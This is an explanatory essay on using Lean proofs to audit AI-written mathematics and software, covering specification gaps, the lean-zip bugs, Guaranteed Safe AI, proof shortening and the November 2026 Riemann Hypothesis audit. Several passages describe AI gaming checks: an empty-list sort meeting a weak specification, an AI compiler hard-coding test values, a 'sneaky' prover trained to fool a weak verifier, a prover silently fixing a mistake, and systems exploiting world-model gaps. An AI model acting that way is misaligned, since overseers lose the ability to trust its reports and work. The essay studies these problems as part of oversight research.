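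The volume of new work is stronger evidence that expert readers are scarce. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once in October. An expert who spent two weeks on each would need about 30 years to check them all. No field has enough spare experts for this, so most of these papers will probably have no expert reader for a long time.

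Kallel and El Louadi want releases to name whoever reviewed the formal statements, give that person's qualifications, and list the definitions that don't come from an established library. They also want journals to credit reviewing formal statements as separate work, and institutions to pay for it where they can.

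## Proofs about programs and AI systems

To audit a verified program, a reviewer reads its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. In Lean, people write programs and proofs in the same language, so a theorem can refer directly to the program's functions. Lean's kernel then checks the proof that those functions meet the specification, so nobody has to read the code or the proof.

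### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts lists of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The system could deliver this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that no element of the output is greater than a later one. An empty list has no elements, so the theorem is true and its proof is a single word.

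The author of the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. The obvious repair is to demand that a number occur in the output exactly when it occurs in the input, but then a function may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If the author also demands equal length, [1, 1, 3] still passes. The requirement that works is

```
(sort xs).Perm xs
```

which means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Together with the ordering requirement, it leaves exactly one possible output for each input. It doesn't limit how long the function takes, though, and if the list held people sorted by age, two people of the same age could come out in either order.

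In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that a proof cannot be gamed, because it covers every input. He contrasts this with an AI-written C compiler that hard-codes values to pass its tests. But the empty-list function meets its specification without sorting anything, so his claim holds only if the specification is right. He also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, that program could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining number. An AI system would then write a fast version and prove that the two always agree. A reviewer can run the slow program on a few examples, which would expose an empty output.

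### 93 lines out of 61,000

The part that people have to read can be very small. In *Formally verified 3D CSG*, a developer who posts as permute describes a Lean program that computes the overlap of two solid shapes, each given as a triangle mesh. AI wrote more than 1,000 lines of code and more than 60,000 lines of proof. A reviewer has to read only the 93 lines of specification.

Those lines still take thought. For example, permute's definition of the solid inside a mesh leaves out the surface. If it included the surface, two cubes that touch along a face would overlap in a flat square, which is not a solid. For a program that joins shapes, the definition must include the surface, because joining two cubes without their surfaces would leave out the shared face, which lies inside the joined block. One reader of the post expected thousands of lines of bad AI code to be easier to understand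 than 93 lines like these. The experiments on reading specifications described earlier suggest that this worry is reasonable.

The proof also covers only part of what a user sees. permute noticed what looked like holes in a displayed shape. The verified function uses exact fractions, and the unverified code that converts them to limited-precision numbers for the graphics card had overflowed. Another reader pointed out that the proof doesn't cover Lean's compiler, which is unverified. The same is true of the verified checkers written in Lean.

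### What lean-zip's main theorem covers

The C library zlib compresses data in countless software systems. De Moura reports that Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean, with little guidance and no special tools. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed the library's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The result is called lean-zip. With shorter names and the types left out, its main theorem is

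```
∀ data level,  size data < 2^30  →  decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and the condition before the arrow limits the data to less than a gigabyte. The conclusion is that decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. The gigabyte limit comes from a step budget that Claude used in the proof, and de Moura expects such artefacts to disappear. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) show a later version in which the caller chooses the maximum size.

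This theorem would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, or if `compress` used a private format that no other program could read. The library's tests guard against both possibilities. In an earlier Coq project, Senjak (2018) addressed the format more directly by formalising the published standard for DEFLATE, the compression method at the core of zlib. Theorems can then refer to that standard, which is independent of the program.

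The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. It may not apply to files from unknown sources, including those sent by attackers, because lean-zip may not have produced them.

### Two defects outside the theorem

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a tester had a Claude agent search for bugs in lean-zip, the verified program. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery of two defects.

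One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of each compressed entry. The parser requested that many bytes of memory without checking that the file was large enough to contain the entry. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The bug did not contradict any proof, because lean-zip has no theorems about the archive parser.

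The other defect was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. On a 64-bit machine, whole numbers start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, so the largest possible *n* gives

```
(2^64 − 1) + 24  =  2^64 + 23  →  23
```

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read as much of the file as it could into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The defect affected every version of Lean up to April 2026. No theorem about lean-zip's functions could have ruled it out, because in Lean's logic a byte array is only a sequence of bytes, without an address or reserved space. A second, independent kernel wouldn't have helped either, because it can check the proof without Lean's runtime, but the compiled program still needs that runtime.

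The lean-zip parser exposed the program to both defects because it did not reject entries larger than the file. That check would have kept the crafted ZIP files from reaching the runtime's faulty calculation. Proving the short theorem that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would therefore have protected lean-zip, but not other Lean programs.

The post also shows how easily unverified code can be called "verified". It reports near the start that nobody had verified the archive parser, but its description of the test setup calls all the code under test verified, including the ZIP handling. An auditor can avoid this mistake by listing every function that receives outside data, along with the theorems about each. Such a list would have shown no theorems about the archive parser.

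The main theorem also doesn't explain the clean result for lean-zip's own code, because it doesn't cover memory. That result is due in large part to Lean's type system, which excludes many of the errors that have recurred in C versions of zlib. CompCert, the verified C compiler, provides better evidence for the value of proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* cites a 2011 study that tested CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

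Developers can also reduce the unverified software that a program depends on. A researcher at zkSecurity has AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean, which removes the compiler and the runtime from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the processor and the formal description of its instructions, as it does for Candle.

### Bounding an AI system by proof

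Some researchers want similar guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot provide such guarantees, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

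For example, suppose that an AI system controls a refrigerator for vaccines. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the temperature differs from its target. Each minute the system chooses a correction *u*, and the surroundings add a disturbance *d*:

```
world model:     next x = x + u + d,  with d between −1 and 1
specification:   x always stays between −5 and 5
```

The verifier must show that whenever *x* is between −5 and 5, the system chooses a *u* that brings *x* + *u* between −4 and 4. The disturbance then cannot push the next *x* out of the safe range, so a refrigerator that starts in the range stays there. This guarantee holds even if the AI system is a neural network with millions of parameters that nobody understands. But if someone leaves the door open and *d* reaches 3, *x* can reach 7 and the vaccines spoil, even though the proof is still valid.

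A person therefore has to be able to read the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people need not understand the AI system or the proof, only the simple proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. They want the world model to be interpretable and open to audit. In a Lean audit, the world model would be among the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. But an auditor also has to compare it with a real refrigerator, which requires knowledge of engineering more than mathematics.

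Small errors in a world model add up. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and a proof covers *n* steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. All of that uncertainty comes from the model, so a better proof would not reduce it.

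### The proposal in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. Its aims were to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its behaviour.

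The programme has since stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme has moved £18 million from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

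The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme offers a good precedent, since its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Work on world models has progressed less than work on proofs about software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early results on measuring a learned model's error, but presents agents that learn formally analysable models as a vision for the future.

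### Can harm be written as a formula?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

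Biology and society are harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. With misinformation, a chatbot's developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and so can't tell whose minds to model. Even the definition of misinformation is unclear, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

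Ammann answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One reply from the proposal's defenders is that Dickson attacks a broader claim than theirs. As a commenter on his essay points out, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a body. A specification could forbid every sequence on a published list. A program can check sequences against the list, and a biologist can read it. But this would not stop a new pathogen, or harmless-looking fragments that somebody joins later.

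The reply is convincing for specifications as narrow as this. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give much more demanding examples, such as a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans". They acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. Dickson's objection is strong here, because there is no accepted formula for harm in general.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage for an auditor. They further argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less persuasive, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's own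 world model may also be unreadable.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours. For instance, a self-driving car might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. In the two seconds the car needs to stop, the pedestrian can reach any point within 6 metres, so the car has to avoid that entire circle but doesn't have to predict where the pedestrian will go.

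A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what the equivalent would be for human psychology, where the danger is that an AI system will manipulate people. No similar limit is known for what someone can be talked into. A model that allowed every conceivable reaction to a sentence would include harmful ones, so the verifier would have to reject almost any conversation.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. But he denies that this can replace other AI safety work, and he thinks developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

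### Does proof extend human oversight?

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues for formal methods as a form of oversight. AI systems produce text faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim it and trust it. Lean reduces what they must read to the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, though Miranda acknowledges that people may read even these carelessly.

Miranda's main example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean-zip is a harder test of the argument because it is a program that has to run. A reviewer who understood every word of its main theorem would have known that decompression reverses compression, but would have had no reason to suspect either defect. To oversee the program, the reviewer also needed to know which functions had no theorems and what other software it depended on. That information is still much shorter than the code, so Miranda's argument holds,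 but a person has to audit both the theorem statement and the limits of the proof, which the statement doesn't list.

Testing is useful there, since the agent found both defects over a weekend, but it is a poor substitute for proof inside those limits. According to permute, fuzzing would miss the special cases in the geometry program because they are too rare.

Another question is who decides what a program should do. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device expresses values as well as logic. Publishing the specification lets people see and challenge those choices, but no proof can settle them. He suggests that AI systems could explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read Lean, but that would bring back the problems of back-translation.

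A proof about an AI system's behaviour does not cover anything that the world model leaves out, and the system itself may exploit these gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. The empty-list function is a harmless example. It meets the requirement for ordered output more simply than any real sorting function, so a system that looks for the easiest way to satisfy that specification is likely to choose it.

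## Turning a checked proof into an explanation

A valid proof can settle a question without giving mathematicians a reason for the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a November Financial Times article, the result spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, some technical complications in his own research. But he found its reasoning hard to follow, and nobody had yet verified it. Vedomosti's *FT*, another summary, adds that Kim didn't know whether anyone understood the proof by then.

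If the proof is correct, Kim can cite the result, but he can't easily adapt it. If his next problem concerns a slightly different case, he has no way to tell which parts of the argument still work. A Lean certificate wouldn't change that. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers of the others can't see how the model reached them.

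### The proof as a graph

The outline of an opaque formal proof is the easiest part to recover. A Lean proof term contains the name of every earlier theorem it uses, so a program can collect these names and build a dependency graph, with an arrow from each theorem to those that rely on it.

Suppose an AI system has proved, in 95 lines of Lean, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Its lemmas are called `aux_1` to `aux_7`. The graph below replaces these names with letters and gives line counts in brackets. All remainders are on division by 4, and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

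```
A (4) ───┐
         ├──> C (40) ──┐
B (15) ──┘             │
                       ├──> theorem (5)
D (6) ─────> E (12) ───┤
                       │
F (3) ─────────────────┘

G (10)

A  if two numbers leave remainder 1, so does their product
B  every number above 1 has a prime factor
C  a number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3
D  every number from 1 to n divides n!
E  every prime factor of 4·n! − 1 is greater than n
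F  4·n! − 1 leaves remainder 3
G  n! is even if n is at least 2
```

No arrow leads from G to the theorem, so an editor can delete G safely and easily. But this may not achieve much. In the Fermat proof, the unused theorems that The Next Web counted make up less than 3% of the total.

The next step is to find the lemmas on which most of the proof depends. A good test is how much of the proof would become unnecessary if the reader took a given lemma for granted. This works better than counting arrows, because the most heavily used facts in a large library are trivial ones such as *x* + 0 = *x*. Granting C removes A, B and C, which is 59 of the 85 lines left after G has gone. Granting E removes 18. So the proof has two main parts. The longer part, C, supplies a prime with the right remainder, and E makes sure that the prime is large. Line counts can mislead, though, because a long lemma may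 be routine. B, for example, is in every textbook, and a human writer would skip it.

With the outline in hand, somebody can write the prose:

> Given *n*, let *N* = 4·*n*! − 1. *N* is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If all its prime factors left remainder 1, so would *N*, so some prime factor *p* leaves remainder 3. If *p* were at most *n*, it would divide *n*! and therefore 4·*n*!. It would then also divide 4·*n*! − *N*, which is 1. So *p* is greater than *n*.

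For *n* = 4, *N* is 95, or 5 × 19, and the prime is 19.

In a file of a million lines, even the raw graph is too big to read, and the proof of a single lemma can run to thousands of lines. Proofs that long need to be shorter or better organised before anyone can describe them.

### Making machine-written proofs shorter

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model for this purpose. They reasoned that provers trained by reinforcement learning write convoluted proofs because they are rewarded only for correctness. One system's Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

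Training needed no human examples. The model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and Lean discarded those that failed. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the two proofs became a training pair for the next round of training. For a new proof, a simple program first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes 64 candidates, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the input for another round. After six rounds, Gu and colleagues ran two more with 1,024 candidates each.

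*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a searchable collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies instead of training the model. Each strategy has a description of when to apply it. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the organisation of proofs instead of their length.

| Study | Proofs | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 194 from miniF2F (school competitions) | 87% |
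| Gu and colleagues | 75 from PutnamBench (university competition) | 57% |
| Gu and colleagues | 4 from the 2025 IMO | 49% |
| Lu and colleagues | competition problems | over 70% |
| Lu and colleagues | research projects | over 20% |
| Fu and colleagues | 96 from PutnamBench | 6.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition | 4.5% |

The first two studies count tokens and the third counts words, and the sets of proofs differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The proofs that most need shortening shrink least. On PutnamBench, Gu and colleagues cut the average length by 45%, from 1,468 tokens to 811. The table's figure is higher, at 57%, because short proofs lost a larger share of their length than long ones. The 4,357-line proof lost 44% of its tokens, which would leave about 2,400 lines if the line count shrank in proportion. Research code is also difficult because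 its proofs draw on many lemmas from Mathlib and from their own project, so the model has to reason about a larger and less familiar context.

Gu and colleagues assume that shorter proofs are easier to understand, but their main experiments measure length, checking speed and the value of the proofs as training data. Their measure of length ignores comments, so the model is neither penalized nor rewarded for writing helpful ones. Naming an intermediate fact does add tokens, so the model gains by removing it.

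Fu and colleagues tried to measure readability. Their system works in four stages, each starting afresh from the file the previous stage produced. It extracts fragments from the proof, designs general helper lemmas to cover them, proves those lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. A second model, which doesn't have to handle Lean's error messages, helps choose the fragments and design the lemmas.

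A problem from the 1968 Putnam competition illustrates this. The task is to prove that for any sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any Kₙ. The idea is to choose, for each *n*, a rational *q*ₙ outside Kₙ but within 1/(*n* + 1) of 0. These numbers converge to 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. No Kₙ contains this set, because *q*ₙ is not in Kₙ.

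The machine-written proof took 86 lines and obscured this idea. It proved compactness directly from the definition, by taking an arbitrary collection of open sets that cover the points and picking out finitely many that still cover them. An ordinary AI refactoring moved that passage almost unchanged into a separate lemma, leaving 84 lines. The four-stage system instead proved that a sequence whose *n*th term is within 1/(*n* + 1) of a point converges to that point. Mathlib already has the theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact, so the long passage was no longer needed and the proof shrank to 52 lines. Much of the gain came from using convergence, a concept the original proof did without. When no existing concept fits, introducing a definition helps in the same way. Even the single letter *p* in the example from Wolfram's axiom made a long equation easier to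 follow.

On PutnamBench, an AI judge gave the restructured proofs an average of 4.18 for human readability, against 3.67 for the ordinary refactoring. People reviewed 28 problems using the same criteria and preferred the same version as the judge in 75% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a further comparison, which the paper describes as being against the original proofs, the system had a higher average score but lost on 52.2% of the problems and won on 39.1%. The higher average seems to come from large improvements on a minority of problems.

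### Why shorter is not always clearer

The shortest possible proof would often be a single call to a powerful search program, which would teach the reader nothing. Readers need to be able to tell what each step does. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who has written some of Lean's tactics, makes this point with many examples in her talk *Proofs and the tools they use* (2025). She sets AI-generated proofs beside versions that she cleaned up or replaced. Much of the AI code was irrelevant, because the models added steps that the tactics they used could have handled alone.

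She favours proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm that does one precisely defined job. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO asks for a proof that if *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle, then

```
a²b(a−b) + b²c(b−c) + c²a(c−a)  ≥  0
```

Macbeth's solution begins with a different expression:

```
  (a+b−c)(c+a−b)(c−a)²
+ (b+c−a)(a+b−c)(a−b)²
+ (c+a−b)(b+c−a)(b−c)²
```

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so the unsquared brackets are positive. Squares are never negative, so the whole expression is at least 0. Expanding it and halving the result gives the left-hand side of the problem. For sides 2, 3 and 4, the long expression is 32 and the original is 16. One algorithm can confirm the sign and another the algebra. The reader knows what each has established and doesn't need to see the calculation.

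Macbeth describes this style as "hard to write but easy to read". The hard part is finding the long expression, and the proof doesn't show how anyone would think of it. So even a very readable proof may leave out something a mathematician would like to know.

Proofs in this style can also be slower to check. A 1987 competition problem concerns whole numbers *x* and *y* with *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Macbeth's proof uses the fact that *y*² is at most 517, so *y* lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean try all 45 values. People can follow this at once. But Gu and colleagues also found this method in some simplified proofs that had become much slower to check, so a system that minimises checking time would avoid it.

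AI systems rarely wrote in this style at the time of the talk. Macbeth suggested that they had seen few examples, since people seldom write mathematics that way. One key tactic also replaces itself with its result when it runs, so finished Lean files contain no uses of it for a model to learn from.

### Rewarding legibility

Macbeth also asked whether training could reward proofs that people can understand. OpenAI researchers had already tried something similar with solutions in ordinary prose. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-authors, 2024) found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder for people to check.

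They therefore trained a second, much weaker model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The stronger model earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. Training for legibility also reduced performance, as the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone.

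In later work on formal proofs, Lean replaced the weak verifier, and Lean accepts any valid proof, however hard it is to read. Researchers who tried to simplify proofs mostly chose goals that a program can compute, and this was still true in November 2026. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the system that won the open-source track of a competition on refactoring Lean proofs. The system aims to shorten proofs and reduce the computation needed to check them, while keeping them valid in several versions of Lean. Fu and colleagues use criteria that come closer to legibility, but they use them to score finished proofs, not as a training reward.

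Kirchner's game would have to change to work for Lean proofs, because its weak reader judges whether a solution is correct, and Lean's kernel already checks that. The reader would need a different task that requires understanding the argument.

### What Buzzard recovered from 1.2 million lines

An expert can learn a lot from AI-written code without this tidying. OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about distances between points relies on a deep theorem of number theory from the 1960s. Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes two formal versions that followed. The first, from the company Logical Intelligence, proved only that the theorem implies the counterexample. In late June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced the second, which assumes only the axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written it in three weeks. It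 is 1.2 million lines long, about half the size of Mathlib.

The theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, which describes certain extensions of a number system through the arithmetic of that system. In 2025 Buzzard thought formalising the theory was a fantasy. He ran Sol's code in a sandbox and soon recognised that it contained proofs of some very hard theorems in the subject. He judged the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent".

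So an expert could find out which theorems were there and confirm that Lean accepts them without following the proofs. But class field theory is about a century old, and Buzzard knew what its theorems ought to look like. If an AI system invents its own intermediate concepts for a new result, readers can't look up in a textbook which of its thousands of lemmas are important.

Recognising a theorem also doesn't tell readers how Sol proved it. Xena Project notes that class field theory still has no short proofs. Number theorists would want to know if Sol had found a shortcut, but to find out they would have to compare the dependency graph of Sol's proof with the textbook proof.

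Another case in the same post took Buzzard less than five minutes. A colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which are geometric counterparts of groups. In an ordinary group of four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 where the corresponding rule fails. Buzzard declined to read the prose and asked for a Lean version. He received a 1,076-line file and confirmed that its statement used only Mathlib's concepts and claimed a counterexample, and that its proof compiled. He then knew that the answer to Grothendieck's question was no. These checks would have given him the same confidence whether or not the file contained an interesting idea.

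Mathematicians can build on such code before anyone explains it. Commenting on Anthropic's Fermat proof, Buzzard told the company that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. Later theorems can then depend on code that no person understands, and explanations of those theorems will stop at that code.

### Accounts that are fluent and wrong

A language model can also write the prose explanation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post about a physics result that OpenAI announced in October 2026, reports that the physicists handling the release published the Lean code but withheld a 1,147-page explanation. According to the post, other groups began using AI agents within hours to derive similar documents from the code.

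A proof written in prose may still not explain why the result is true. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans". An attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

A short, pleasant account can be worse, because readers may believe it. Terence Tao of UCLA explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, who emphasised the wrong things, so that readers were warned. AI has removed this warning. Suppose a model summarises the theorem about primes like this:

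> Following Euclid, multiply *n*! by 4 and subtract 1. Every prime factor of the result is greater than *n* and leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, so there are infinitely many such primes.

This explanation reads well, and its conclusion is true, but it wrongly claims that every prime factor leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. For *n* = 4 the result is 5 × 19, and 5 leaves remainder 1. The proof establishes only that some prime factor leaves remainder 3, and the explanation omits lemma C, the step that shows this. Comparing a back-translation of the theorem with the original statement wouldn't reveal these problems, since the theorem is stated correctly.

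One way to test an explanation is to rebuild the formal proof from it. Somebody translates each claim in the prose into a Lean statement, and a prover that hasn't seen the original code must prove or refute it. Here the prover would refute the claim about remainders at *n* = 4. The statements have to be fixed beforehand, because a prover that can change them may correct a mistake without reporting it, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factorisation described earlier.

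Buzzard had two AI models write an exposition of a theory from some classic papers, and he gave it to the developers of a formalization tool. They reported that one claim was false, an error Buzzard had missed when he read the document, and supplied an explicit counterexample.

If rebuilding succeeds, the account describes a valid proof, but perhaps not the one in the file. A model may have given the textbook argument for a famous theorem when the code proves it differently. The dependency graph can reveal this, because the account's main claims should then match none of the lemmas that the theorem uses.

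Another test is to remove a step that the explanation presents as essential and run Lean again. For example, to check the claim that the proof depends on *n*! being even, one can delete lemma G. The proof still passes, so the claim is wrong. Lean's automation must also be unable to prove the deleted fact, or it might do so unnoticed.

A failure is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this proof uses the step. Suppose the account presents the factor 4 in 4·*n*! − 1 as essential. Without it the proof fails at *n* = 3, because 3! − 1 is 5, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. But from *n* = 4 on, *n*! is already a multiple of 4, so *n*! − 1 leaves remainder 3 and the argument works. Starting at 4 is enough, because a prime larger than 4 is also larger than any smaller *n*, so the factor is only a convenience. A person who understands the proof can see this, but Lean's error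 message doesn't show whether the missing step was a convenience or the main idea.

The most demanding test is to have a reader who has seen only the account predict whether the same argument would prove variants of the theorem, such as that there are infinitely many primes of the form 3*k* + 2, 4*k* + 1 or 5*k* + 4. A reader who relied on the faulty summary would probably say yes to all three, since one can always multiply *n*! by something and add or subtract 1.

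The argument works for 3*k* + 2, because a product of numbers with remainder 1 on division by 3 again has remainder 1. It fails for 4*k* + 1. With *n* = 2, adding 1 gives 4·2! + 1 = 9, whose only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It fails for 5*k* + 4 too, since 5·2! − 1 is also 9, and 3 doesn't have that form. The correct account lets a reader predict all three answers, because it identifies the property of remainders that the proof needs.

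Each question has to be about the argument rather than whether the variant is true, because a well-read person or model may remember that there are infinitely many primes of all three forms. The test also needs more than a few questions, since someone who guesses yes or no has a 1 in 8 chance of getting three out of three right, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten out of ten. A second group of readers should answer the same questions without reading the account, to separate what it taught from what readers already knew.

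## The audit of the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He had not written a paper. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he released the proof only as Lean code, split into 14 archive files.

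*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. They found no comments, though a later report mentions one file that had some. The final theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis, and four others state a generalised version of it.

Kevin Buzzard had published his checklist for such claims eight days earlier, in the post "And the proof is checked in Lean". The joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through his four criteria in order (the statement, the build, the match between theorem and statement, and flaws in Lean) and says that all four are met.

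### A statement older than the proof

Alpöge didn't have to write a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in a journal article in July 2025, 16 months before the release, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it since then. Maier adds that volunteers reread the definitions after the release. A doctored copy of Mathlib could have kept the name `riemannZeta` but changed its meaning, so they also confirmed that every Mathlib file used in the build was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

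It was still possible that all these readers had overlooked the same fault. A cross-check through a different statement makes this much less likely. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when

```
σ(n)  <  e^γ · n · log(log n)      for every n > 5040
```

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and e^γ is about 1.781. For *n* = 10,080 the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,877, so the inequality holds narrowly. For *n* = 5,040 it fails, with 19,344 on the left and about 19,237 on the right, so the range starts above that number.

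Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization and obtained Robin's inequality as a theorem in Lean. The inequality involves no complex numbers or zeta function. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been too weak, for example because it was trivially true, deriving the inequality from it would have required proving the real hypothesis along the way. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can therefore read the inequality instead and use Robin's theorem to deduce the Riemann Hypothesis from it. That last step relies on a paper proof, which number theorists have known for four decades.

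### A build that anyone can reproduce

Compiling the archive takes about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof export. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the original export byte for byte. The export is more than 61.5 billion bytes long, about ten times the size of Mathlib's.

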